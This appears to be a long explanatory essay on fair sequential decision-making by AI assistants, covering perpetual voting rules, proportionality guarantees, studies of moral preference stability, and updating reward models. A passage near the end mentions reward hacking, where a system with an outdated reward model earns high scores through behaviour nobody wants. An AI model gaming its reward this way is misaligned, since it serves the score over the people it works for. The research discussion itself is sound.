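One of these rules gives each voter a weight of $1/(s+1)$, where $s$ is the number of past decisions the voter approved. Lackner calls it Perpetual PAV, after Proportional Approval Voting, a method from 1895. Suppose Ann, Carl and Dana always want Thai food, and Bob and Eve always want Indian.

| Dinner | Weight for Thai | Weight for Indian | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
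| 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Thai |
| 2 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Indian |
| 3 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Thai |
| 4 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Thai, on a tie-break |
| 5 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Indian |

Thai food wins three times and Indian food twice. If the tie goes the other way, dinner 4 is Indian and dinner 5 is Thai, so the totals are the same. Under plain majority voting, Thai food would win all five times.

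A three-to-two split matches the sizes of the camps, but it doesn't give the five people equal outcomes. Over ten dinners, Carl would get six he likes and Bob would get four. Torres and colleagues scored the two lecturers' teaching loads by the gap between their totals, and by that kind of score five dinners each would be better. The argument for six to four is that it gives everyone equal influence. Lackner measures a voter's influence on a decision as 1 divided by the number of people who support the chosen option. Carl shares each of his six wins with two others, so his total influence is 6 × 1/3 = 2. Bob shares each of his four wins with one other person, so his total is also 4 × 1/2 = 2.

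Now suppose Ann starts to prefer Indian food after dinner 5. The rule still counts three good dinners for her, because it counts each dinner by the ballot she cast that evening. Her weight is therefore 1/4, like Carl's and Dana's, while Bob and Eve have 1/3 each.

| Dinner | Weight for Thai | Weight for Indian | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.92 | Indian |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Indian |
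| 8 | 0.50 | 0.57 | Indian |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Thai |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.48 | Indian |

The rule responds at once, but it overshoots. Three of the five friends now want Indian food, so a proportional split of these five dinners would be three Indian and two Thai, but the rule gives four Indian and one Thai. Over all ten dinners, the result is six Indian and four Thai, which would be proportional if three friends had wanted Indian food from the start. Judging the past dinners by Ann's new taste would raise her weight to 1/3 but would not change the split.

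The overshoot happens because $1/(s+1)$ counts wins but not how many people shared them. After dinner 5, all five friends had an influence of 1. But Carl and Dana had won three times and Bob and Eve only twice, so once Ann had left Carl and Dana's group, the rule favored Bob and Eve to make up the difference.

Another of Lackner's rules, Perpetual Quota, avoids this. It gives each voter a quota, found by taking the largest share of the group that could agree with them on an option in each vote so far and adding up these shares. Carl's quota after ten dinners is 5 × 60% + 5 × 40% = 5. A voter's weight is the amount by which their quota exceeds the number of decisions they approved. With the same ballots, the rule picks Indian food three times and Thai food twice after Ann's change, so Ann gets six good dinners and everyone else gets five, which exactly matches their quotas.

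### Long waits and easy decisions

A voter can win a proportional share of decisions overall and still lose many in a row. Lackner calls such a run of losses a *dry spell*, and asks whether a rule keeps dry spells below some length that depends only on the number of voters.

Perpetual PAV counts every past win fully against a voter, even wins she got by being easy to please. Suppose that for 20 dinners Bob wants only Indian food, Carl wants only Thai, and Ann is happy with either. The rule alternates between the two, so Ann likes all 20 dinners and the others like ten each. Then Ann comes to want only sushi, while Bob and Carl both want pizza. Ann's weight is 1/21, and Bob and Carl's combined weight starts at 2/11. She loses the next 31 votes before her weight equals theirs, and she would have waited longer if the easy period at the start had been longer.

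Lackner also asks that unanimous decisions leave the other decisions unchanged. Otherwise, whoever sets the agenda could add unanimous decisions to change the outcome of contested ones. In the first example, two evenings at a pizzeria that all five friends like would raise every $s$ to 2. Thai food would then win the first two contested dinners instead of only the first.

The table gives Lackner's results for all eight of his rules. "Proportional" here refers only to the simplest case, in which tastes never change and each voter approves just one option.

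| Rule | How it treats past results | Proportional | Ignores unanimous decisions | Limits dry spells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Ignores them | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual PAV | Weight is $1/(s+1)$ | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Unit-Cost | Adds 1 to the weight after a loss | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Reset | Adds 1 after a loss, returns to 1 after a win | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Equality | Puts those with the fewest wins first | No | Yes | No |
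| Perpetual Nash | Maximises the product of everyone's wins | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Quota | Weight is the shortfall from the quota | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | Winners split a fixed cost, then everyone gains 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With $n$ people voting, Perpetual Reset keeps every dry spell, or run of consecutive losses for one person, shorter than $2n-2$ votes, so one of five friends could lose at most seven times in a row. The bound for Perpetual Consensus is $(n^2+3n)/4$, which is ten for five friends.

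Perpetual Unit-Cost isn't proportional, even though it compensates people directly for their losses. It often gives proportional results with two camps, but if three friends want Thai food, one wants Indian and one wants sushi, it picks Thai for four dinners out of five, and one of the other two friends gets nothing. Perpetual PAV picks Thai three times and Indian and sushi once each. *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, by Lackner and Jan Maly, studies classes of rules that are easy to explain to voters. One class sets weights only by the number of past losses. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, by Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), reports that no rule in this class is proportional, even when tastes are fixed.

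Lackner tested the rules on 10,000 simulated groups of 20 voters, each split into clusters of 14 and 6. Each group made 20 decisions. Perpetual Quota did best overall on the share of voters who had reached their quota and on inequality of influence. A lottery that picks voters in random order and lets each narrow down the options did worse than most of the rules that track past decisions, perhaps because 20 decisions are too few for chance to even out.

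### Guarantees for groups that share a view

A guarantee for individuals doesn't recognise that Bob and Eve have a stronger claim together than either has alone. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, adapt guarantees for groups from the theory of electing committees. If a group of $|S|$ people out of $n$ can agree on an option in $k$ of the rounds, it has a claim to

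$$\left\lfloor k\cdot\frac{|S|}{n}\right\rfloor$$

decisions, where the brackets mean rounding down. Bob and Eve are two-fifths of the friends. If they agree at all ten dinners they can claim four, and if they agree at only five they can claim two. Nobody has to list the groups in advance, because the guarantee covers every possible one.

There are two ways to judge whether a group has received the decisions it is entitled to. *Proportional justified representation* (PJR) counts every decision that at least one member approves. Suppose Bob and Eve both like Indian food, Bob also likes burgers, and Eve also likes sushi. Two burger dinners and two sushi dinners would meet their claim to four, although each of them enjoyed only two. *Extended justified representation* (EJR) requires that at least one member approve all four. Although EJR requires only one satisfied member, those who miss out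 form a smaller group with its own claim.

What a rule can guarantee depends on how much information it has about the future. Chandak and colleagues prove that *Sequential Phragmén*, a rule based on a Swedish proposal of 1894, satisfies PJR while deciding round by round. Each decision creates a load of 1, which is divided among the supporters of the winning option. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest total load on any person as low as possible. Since members of a larger camp each take on less load, Ann's change of taste causes no overshoot. After five dinners everyone has a load of 1, and the next five dinners split three to two in favour of Indian food.

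EJR is harder to satisfy. Chandak and colleagues give an example with eight voters and 16 rounds in which everyone has a budget of 1 and each decision costs its supporters 0.5 in total. Five voters always agree. The other three agree on something else for ten rounds, and then each wants something different. The larger group buys the first ten decisions at 0.1 per person each and runs out of money. The other three still have their full budgets, but each must now pay the full 0.5 alone and so gets only two decisions. EJR entitles one of them to three, because they agreed for ten rounds. The rule fails here because it served the majority first, without any information that the minority would later split up.

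Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025) proved in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* that no rule that sees ballots only as they arrive can always satisfy EJR, even if it knows how many rounds there will be. Proportional Approval Voting satisfies EJR, but it needs all the ballots before the first decision because it chooses the whole sequence of decisions that maximises the sum over voters of $1+1/2+\dots+1/U_i$, where $U_i$ is the number of decisions that voter $i$ approves. An assistant for people whose tastes change can at best predict their future ballots.

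### What is impossible, slow or costly

Lackner shows that no voting rule can always give every voter their quota, even with perfect foresight. For example, if eight people face three yes-or-no decisions and each has a different pattern of answers, then whatever the group decides, one person will disagree with all three outcomes. Half the group shares her answer on each question, so her quota is 1.5 decisions, but none of the decisions match her answers.

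Kozachinskiy and colleagues ask how low a voting rule can keep every person's number of losses. If two people never agree, one of them must lose at least half the time. The more useful case is when any two people rarely clash. Suppose 201 people choose between two places on each of 100 evenings. Ann always objects to the first place, a different pair objects to the second each evening, and everyone else accepts either. A majority vote picks the first place every time, because only Ann objects to it while two people object to the second. Ann loses 100 times, and the other 200 people are each spared one loss.

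Kozachinskiy and colleagues propose a rule that multiplies a person's weight by a fixed factor after every loss and picks the option whose opponents have the least total weight. With a factor of 1.1, Ann's weight passes 2 after eight losses, and she wins from then on. They also prove that any rule that goes further and always sides with whoever has lost most can leave somebody dissatisfied in about half of all rounds, even if no two people clash more than once.

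Checking a finished sequence for fairness can also be slow, which matters to anyone who wants to audit a system from its records. Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues show that verifying PJR or EJR is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Some stronger guarantees are easier to check. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) shows that two guarantees stricter than EJR can always be achieved. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) combines and strengthens them into one that a computer can both achieve and verify in reasonable time.

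Teh's guarantee also protects groups whose members agree only in part. His example is an AI assistant that plans a week of activities for people who like culture, some of whom prefer concerts and others exhibitions. The guarantee depends on the largest number of group members that a single option could please in each round. For a group of six among ten voters, if these numbers are 4, 3, 3 and 2 over four rounds, they add up to 12. Dividing by the ten voters gives 1.2, so at least one member is guaranteed to approve of at least one decision. Like Proportional Approval Voting, Teh's method needs all the ballots in advance.

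Proportionality also lowers total satisfaction. Five Thai dinners please three people each, for a total of 15 across the dinners, while the three-to-two split gives 13. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) shows that in the worst case the ratio between such totals can grow roughly with the square root of the number of voters under PJR, EJR and the stricter version Teh studies. Under the weakest guarantee, which promises a qualifying group only one decision, the loss vanishes when there are many more rounds than voters.

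The results are much less dramatic for real votes. Chandak and colleagues applied their rules to ballots from American elections in 2020 and 2022, treating each voting district as a group deciding many questions at once. Proportional Approval Voting distributed satisfaction more equally than the method the elections used, with an almost negligible loss in average satisfaction. They found a similar gain in equality when they used models of 197 countries' moral preferences as the voters. However, the election ballots were cast under a different system, and people may vote differently once past wins count against them.

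### Reasons to misreport

They would have a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the five friends use Perpetual PAV, and everyone likes the pizzeria on the first two evenings. The next four dinners are contested, and Thai food wins three of them if everyone votes honestly. But Bob can claim on the first two evenings that he wants only sushi. The pizzeria still wins by four votes to one, so Bob eats pizza and keeps his full weight. Thai food then wins only two of the four contested dinners.

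Lackner calls this the *freerider effect* and considers it inherent in fairness over time, since under any rule that gives losers more weight, voters who are seen to win have less influence later. How much a voter can gain by freeriding depends on the rule. Under Perpetual Reset, a win erases all the weight a voter has built up, while under Perpetual Quota, a win shared by many people reduces it only a little. Chandak and colleagues derive from earlier theorems that no proportional rule in this setting is *strategyproof*, so under any such rule a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. They add that the order of the questions can change the outcome of rules that decide round by round, so whoever sets the agenda can manipulate them too.

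Skipping a vote can give a voter more influence later, as a false ballot can, because an absent voter has no recorded win to count against them. But people also miss votes for innocent reasons, and Lackner leaves open how to treat them. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes artificial delegates for absent voters.

An assistant that infers tastes from behaviour would be harder to fool in this way. Bob could still do it, but he would have to leave his pizza uneaten, which is a sacrifice if he likes pizza.

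### Auditing an AI system as if it were a voting rule

Bachmann and colleagues propose applying such criteria to AI systems that nobody designed as voting rules. Their framework treats a deployed system as a function

$$f(X,P_1,\dots,P_n)=Y$$

where $X$ is a request, $P_i$ is what stakeholder $i$ has said they want, and $Y$ is the output. For a fixed request, the system chooses one of many possible outputs in the light of several people's preferences, just as a voting rule does.

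In their university example, a chatbot helps secondary-school students find a course. The education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions. Parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and entry requirements. Eight institutions each want a prominent place. When a student who likes playing and thinking about video games asks what to study, the chatbot lists three computer science degrees.

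One answer can't list all eight universities in three places, so an auditor has to look at many answers, and $X$, the $P_i$ and $Y$ become sequences. Repeatedly leaving out a suitable university then violates temporal fairness, but questions for which that university has nothing suitable don't count against the chatbot. If all eight were equally suitable, a proportional chatbot would list each of them in three-eighths of its answers.

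They don't expect an AI system to always meet such criteria, and suggest measuring how often it fails. To test whether stating a preference ever backfires, an auditor could run the chatbot with and without one stakeholder's input and record which output that stakeholder prefers. The chatbot fails a second test if the stakeholders prefer the output it gives when it ignores all of them to its normal output.

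The paper reports no such audit. An auditor would also need a model of what each stakeholder prefers, unlike a voting theorist, who can read the ballots directly. Any errors in that model would affect the results.

### Whether taking turns is right

All these guarantees assume that a fair share of the decisions is worth having. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin argued that it sometimes isn't. He imagined "checkerboard" laws, such as one that bans abortion for women born in even years and permits it for women born in odd years. If the public is evenly divided, such a law gives each side half of what it wants, but Dworkin expected both sides to be appalled.

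He thought that ordinary ideas of fairness and justice could not explain this reaction. Fairness in his sense is about how much influence each citizen has, and the law gives both sides some influence. Justice is about outcomes, and whichever side is right, the law prevents some of the wrongs that that side's complete defeat would allow. He concluded that people also value *integrity*, which requires a state to treat everyone according to one coherent set of principles. No such set supports the law, because nobody believes that the year of a woman's birth matters to the morality of abortion.

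An AI system could easily produce the same pattern. Suppose a moderation system applied one camp's standard for offensive posts on odd days and the other camp's on even days. It would satisfy every guarantee in this section, but it could delete one person's post and leave up an identical one published the next day.

Dworkin grants that turn-taking is a fair compromise, in that it shows equal respect for people who disagree. He objects that the resulting rule is incoherent, which a fair process doesn't fix. Appealing to equal respect as the principle behind turn-taking therefore doesn't answer him.

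A better reply is that taking turns compensates people only if those who lose now can get their turn later. Bob loses on Monday but can get his turn on Tuesday. A woman born in an even year gains nothing from the freedom of women born in odd years, and the author of a deleted post gains nothing when someone else's post stays up. Alternating between the opposing camps' rules doesn't compensate the people subject to them. This explains much of what is wrong with checkerboard laws, and the same objection doesn't apply to the five friends. It doesn't fully answer Dworkin, since many people would still find a law unprincipled if it changed every year for everyone.

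A voting rule can also share out whole questions instead of splitting each one. Chandak and colleagues suggest their rules for coalition governments, which have to agree on a programme covering many issues. One party might decide transport policy and another school policy, and every citizen would then live under the same rules on both. This avoids the arbitrary line between similar cases, although a party that cares only about schools may find control of transport poor compensation. *Storable votes*, a method by the economist Alessandra Casella that Lackner discusses, lets people save votes for the questions that matter most to them, but minorities then have to vote strategically to get a fair share.

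Dworkin did not object to arbitrary divisions in matters that don't involve principle, such as parking on alternate sides of a street on alternate days. Food is usually such a matter, but not if a friend thinks eating meat is wrong. She may still prefer a schedule with some vegetarian dinners to one with none, but having had her turn won't make the steakhouse evenings seem fair to her. If Bob has a dangerous allergy, the assistant should exclude the restaurants that could harm him before anyone votes.

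Alternation also works badly when one decision builds on another. A city that closed its centre to cars in odd years and reopened it in even years would pay for both conversions and get the full benefit of neither. The voting models treat the rounds as separate, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that in many applications they aren't. Longer turns can reduce this waste, but each side then waits longer for its next turn.

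Taking turns therefore suits frequent, self-contained decisions with modest stakes, where the people who lose today will be there to benefit later. Klassen and colleagues also suggest queues as a model, which would suit people whose needs arise at different times. For the university chatbot, rotation is harmless as long as the courses suit the student equally well. If one course is clearly better for the student, listing another because its university is overdue for a turn gives that student a worse suggestion for the sake of fairness among universities. The student will probably ask only once, and so won't benefit from later turns.

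## Telling a change of values from noise

The examples so far assume that the assistant knows when Ann's taste has changed. In practice, it would see only that she asked for Thai food last week and Indian food this week. She may have changed her mind, she may like both about equally, or she may have been too tired to choose carefully. If the assistant treats every such difference as a change of values, it will keep revising its record of her preferences because of chance choices, but if it treats every difference as noise, it will keep acting on preferences she no longer has.

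Researchers who train AI systems on people's moral judgements usually collect those judgements only once, so they can't measure how often people would answer differently on another day. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected judgements from the same people several times.

### Repeating the question

They asked people who should get a kidney when two patients need one and only one is available. They recruited participants through the survey company Qualtrics and invited them to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. In each session, a participant compared 60 pairs of imaginary patients. The descriptions covered eight features: child dependants, years of life gained from the transplant, alcohol consumption before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance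 that the patient's body would reject the kidney.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The results are based on the 404, who may be more patient or more interested in the subject than the others. The sessions spanned up to two weeks, but people who completed all five took just over eight days on average.

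Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and features each time so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. In one of the easier pairs, patient A stood to gain five more years of life than patient B, but B looked better on the other seven features. In the hardest pairs, each patient looked better on four features.

*Response stability* is the share of a participant's answers to a repeated pair that match their usual answer:

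$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{\text{times the participant chose their usual patient}}{\text{times the pair appeared}}$$

Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

This measure ignores the order of the answers. Someone who chose A five times and then B five times scores 0.5, and so does someone who alternated between them, although alternating looks much less like a change of mind. The measure also makes random answers look fairly stable. Answering by coin toss would score 0.62 on average over ten showings, and 0.66 over the six showings in three sessions.

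Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals are more than random noise, because they were more common on pairs that a participant found difficult, among participants who weighed more features, and, to a modest extent, when people took longer to answer. But noise would also produce more reversals on difficult pairs. The researchers estimated difficulty with a standard model that gives each feature a weight and adds up a score for each patient. The scores determine the odds of choosing A:

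$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B$$

The participant chooses A 95% of the time if A's score is higher by 3, but only 62% of the time if it is higher by 0.5. So someone whose weights never change will still reverse many close decisions.

### Comparing whole sessions

To see whether participants changed how they decided, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session. They then used these models to predict 10,000 random pairs and counted how often the predictions from two sessions matched. *Model stability* corrects this for matches that would occur by chance:

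$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two models match on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the model stability is 0.6.

Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. This correlation is weak, but it is better evidence of lasting change than the reversals are, because steady noise would lower agreement equally whether the sessions were two days apart or eight. Boredom could also explain the fall, since people may get more bored as a long survey goes on.

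Some disagreement between models is unavoidable, because 60 answers are too few to determine precisely how someone weighs eight features. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how much disagreement to expect. They had run two smaller kidney studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed 19 people in one and 52 in the other. They also wrote a fixed rule that ranks the features and chooses between patients by the highest-ranked feature on which they differ. They applied this rule to the pairs participants had seen and fitted models to the rule's choices as they had to the participants' answers.

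| Average agreement between models | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions answered by the fixed rule | 88% | 89% |
| Sessions answered by the same person | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |

So people were about 8 percentage points less consistent than a rule that never changes, and only about 6 points more consistent with themselves than with one another. The 6-point gap is probably smaller than the true difference, because the models of different people used all of their sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and were noisier.

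In the larger study, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on uncontroversial pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer to a repeated pair at least once. Accidental choices explain little of this inconsistency, since participants could take back a choice before confirming it and did so less than 2% of the time on any repeated pair.

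Boerstler and colleagues suggest indifference as another explanation. Someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without any change in values. The choice still matters to the patients, so a system that learns from these answers should record that the person had no clear preference. Asking only easy questions is a poor way to avoid this problem, because close decisions reveal the most about how someone weighs the features.

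### Worse predictions for some people than for others

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups. "Unstable" therefore means less stable than the median participant.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of the sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied increasingly on the most important one |
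| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same trend, but starting with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and their importance shifted a lot |

The shifts in the last group are weaker evidence of a change in values than they seem. The researchers measured them by adding up the squared changes in each feature's importance from session to session. This total can never fall, so it would rise even for someone who answered at random.

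The researchers then tested how well AI models could predict each group's choices. They trained small neural networks, each on one person's answers, and tested them on answers held back from training. With one type of network, the error rate was 0.16 higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable, and another type gave similar results. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on half of everybody's answers. The difference between the same two groups was only 0.05, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which used preferences gathered over two weeks, also reports that individual models predicted better than group models.

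Part of the 0.16 difference may be impossible to remove. If someone gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time and departs from it at random, no model can predict more than 80% of their answers to that question. But random departures don't explain why a model would get worse as time passes after training. When the researchers trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones, the error for the least stable group rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. In the fourth, the rise narrowly missed statistical significance. Further regressions in the paper's appendix show that error also rose slightly for the most stable group in three of the four tests.

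When a system shares decisions among people, those whose preferences it predicts less accurately get a smaller real share. Suppose the assistant gives Ann and Bob ten dinners each, and its model picks a suitable restaurant 90% of the time for Ann and 74% for Bob. Ann gets nine good dinners and Bob gets seven or eight. If the status function relies on the same model's predictions, the assistant will record ten good dinners for each of them.

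### What choices leave out

The 196 people with stable answers relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Or their later answers may be better because practice helped them work out what matters to them, as psychologists have found when people construct preferences while choosing. Fatigue and practice can produce exactly the same choices, but they call for opposite responses from an AI system.

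People who kept using many features and reversing their answers present a similar problem. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case a system should keep asking. Or they may believe that each decision about someone's life deserves a fresh look. If so, the system could follow their current judgement and point out the inconsistencies. Keswani and colleagues conclude that this is a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone, and that researchers need data about people's reasons.

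An assistant could easily separate some of these cases by asking people for their reasons. If Ann stops ordering steak, "I think eating animals is wrong" calls for a different response from "I had steak for lunch". However, people don't always know what drives their choices. The researchers asked those who completed all five sessions to score the importance of each feature, and compared these scores with the importance estimated from their choices. The mismatch was largest among people with stable answers, apparently because they named more features than they used. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

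They gave these accounts only after the last session, so the accounts can't explain why someone decided differently in the first session. A better study would ask for reasons at both times, though even that could affect the result. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) points out that repeated interviews may prompt people to reflect on a subject and so change the attitudes researchers want to measure.

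### Change over years and generations

Two weeks is a short time in which to change one's moral views. Sociologists have studied longer periods with panel surveys, which interview the same people again after several years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two accounts of what happens between interviews. In the *active updating* model, each answer starts from the last one:

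$$y_t=y_{t-1}+v_t$$

In the *settled dispositions* model, each answer starts from a fixed personal baseline $U$:

$$y_t=U+v_t$$

In both models, $v_t$ stands for whatever influences the person at the time. Its effect lasts under active updating, but is gone by the next interview under settled dispositions.

Three interviews are enough to distinguish active updating from settled dispositions. Under active updating, people who change their answer between the first and second interviews should mostly keep the new answer at the third. Under settled dispositions, either of the first two answers could have been the departure from the person's baseline, so only about half of these people should keep the new one.

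In three interviews, 2,259 Americans were asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If people's underlying dispositions were settled, we would expect about 129 of the 257 to keep the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. The 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change.

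Kiley and Vaisey applied this method to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using interviews from 2006 to 2014. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 questions, and no more than 5% of the sample changed lastingly on any of the others. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the same questions separately for each group of interviewees. A model of settled dispositions fitted the answers better in 71% of 536 cases, a model of active updating fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. They conclude that researchers should assume by default that a change in someone's answer won't last.

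That is a reasonable default for predicting Ann's tastes next year, but it doesn't mean the assistant should ignore what she wants tonight. The method can't distinguish a mistaken answer from a real preference that soon passes. If Ann wants Indian food for only one evening, the assistant should still book an Indian restaurant that evening. A passing mood is a much worse basis for deciding which patient gets a kidney.

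Studies of longer periods find more change. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) examined 428 measures from panel surveys in five countries. Reviewing this debate in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report that Lersch found lasting change on 297 of the measures, but that people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They argue that the two sides disagree mainly because they ask whether people change rather than how much. In their own analysis of 609 questions, they find that lasting change within individuals is common but generally small.

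An average change of 0.07 standard deviations could mean that everyone changed by that amount, or that 7% of people changed by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't change. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, point out that the earlier studies can't distinguish such cases. An AI system that serves individuals could leave everyone's record unchanged for years in the first case, but doing so in the second would make it badly wrong about one person in fourteen.

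The general stability has exceptions. Answers to all six of Kiley and Vaisey's questions about gay rights showed lasting change, during a period of intense public debate. Where Kiley and Vaisey found age differences, people under 30 mostly changed more than older people. Public behaviour such as going to church changed more durably than private attitudes, perhaps because such behaviour creates relationships that help to sustain it.

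Confidence in the executive branch of the US government showed the most lasting change, but mainly among people whose first two interviews came before and after the presidency changed hands in 2009. They were judging a different administration and may have been using the same values. Ann's assistant could make a similar mistake by concluding that she no longer likes Thai food when she stops going to a Thai restaurant after its chef leaves.

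The values of whole societies can change a lot even though individuals change little. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later this opinion was so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. The panel results broadly support an explanation by *cohort replacement*, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Cohort replacement seems to matter most for subjects that people find hard to discuss, a pattern that *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) found across 56 survey questions in eight countries.

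Ageing and generational change can also hide each other's effects. Kratz (2025) studied concerns about immigration in a long-running German panel and found that attitudes became more polarised both as people aged and from one generation to the next. The study also found that the generational trend can obscure the effect of ageing.

Because of cohort replacement, a system can track its original stakeholders perfectly and still fall behind the population it serves. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 adults support a policy. If ten supporters die and ten opponents reach adulthood, support falls to 50, although nobody has changed their mind. The system has to add new people to detect this, because asking the original ones more often won't reveal it.

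Lasting changes in a person's values are rare, so a single new answer is weak evidence of one. Suppose Ann reports her real view 90% of the time, there is a 2% chance that this view changed over the winter, and the assistant starts with no idea which of two views she holds. If she gives one answer in autumn and the opposite answer in spring, the chance that her view really changed is about 9%. If she gives the same answer twice in autumn and the opposite answer twice in spring, the chance is 45%, and with three answers in each season it is 88%. If the initial chance of a change is 10%, as it might be for a young person during a heated public debate, one new answer raises it to 34%. The next section describes methods that give older answers less weight. These methods also have to balance the risk of reacting to noise against the risk of reacting too late.

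### When a change should count

Repeated answers can show that a change has lasted, but not that an AI system should respect it. False stories may turn a man into a conspiracy theorist for life, while someone in mourning may have good reasons to want different things for just a month. Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if, for example, it comes from more experience and reflection. They would ignore changes that come from tiredness or lapses of attention, but they don't offer a test for telling the two kinds apart. Four possible tests are whether the person learned something, thought it over, endorses the result, and was free from manipulation.

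A test based on new information is the easiest to defend. If Ann gives up meat after learning how farms treat animals, her new view rests on something she didn't know before. But participants in the kidney studies saw the same descriptions every time, so anyone who came to care more about dependants and less about waiting time had learned nothing new about the patients. The test would reject that change, however carefully they had considered it. It would also accept a change caused by a one-sided selection of true facts.

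Requiring reflection would handle the kidney case better, but a system can't easily observe reflection. Time spent is a poor substitute. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one controversial pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 seconds for their usual ones. Long consideration may therefore indicate a close decision rather than a settled new view. Many good changes also involve little deliberate thought. A father may come to accept gay marriage because his son is gay, without working through the arguments.

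The system could instead ask people whether they endorse the change. This respects their authority over their own values, but the conspiracy theorist would endorse his change too. Asking people in advance is no better, because someone who supported a ban on interracial marriage in 1972 might have been horrified to learn that he would later oppose it. A more demanding test would be to ask whether the person still endorses the new value after learning how they came to hold it. This would catch some deception, but it requires an accurate account of the causes, which both the person and the system may lack.

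Ruling out manipulation deals with the case of the conspiracy theorist, but it isn't enough by itself because it doesn't exclude changes caused by tiredness. It also requires distinguishing manipulation from ordinary influence, and by any plausible definition, advertisers, friends, teachers and preachers all do some of both. The test is hardest to apply when the AI system may have caused the change, because the system then helps to judge its own conduct.

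Requiring a change to pass all four tests would be too strict and would favour old values over new ones. Ann's liking for steak probably came from her parents' cooking, without much information or reflection, and nobody tested it before the assistant began to act on it. If the assistant keeps booking steakhouses until her objection to meat passes every test, it holds her new values to a standard her old ones never met. For dinner, it should believe her, since a mistake would affect one evening and she can correct it the next day. A policy for allocating kidneys justifies more caution, including repeated questions and a request for reasons, but the policy already in force should have to pass the same tests.

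## Updating a model of people's values

Once an assistant has good evidence that Ann's values have changed, it still has to update its model of her. The obvious way is to repeat the process that produced the model. For a chatbot, developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict these choices, and train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If preferences shift and the reward model stays the same, its scores will predict people's choices poorly. Keswani and colleagues cite simulations in which an outdated reward model led to *reward hacking*, where a system earns high scores by behaving in ways that nobody wants.

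Repeating the whole process takes a lot of resources, and Rachel Freedman argues in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that developers will put it off or skip it. The result would be *value lock-in*, in which the values of one period persist because systems built on them hold back later change. Her method does the resource-intensive part once and repeats only a part that takes few resources.

### A few numbers for each person

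The expensive part is learning a *reward basis*, a small set of scoring functions that everybody's model shares. People differ only in how much weight each function gets. If $V$ is the list of scoring functions and $w_n$ is the list of person $n$'s weights, that person's reward model is

$$R_n=w_n\cdot V$$

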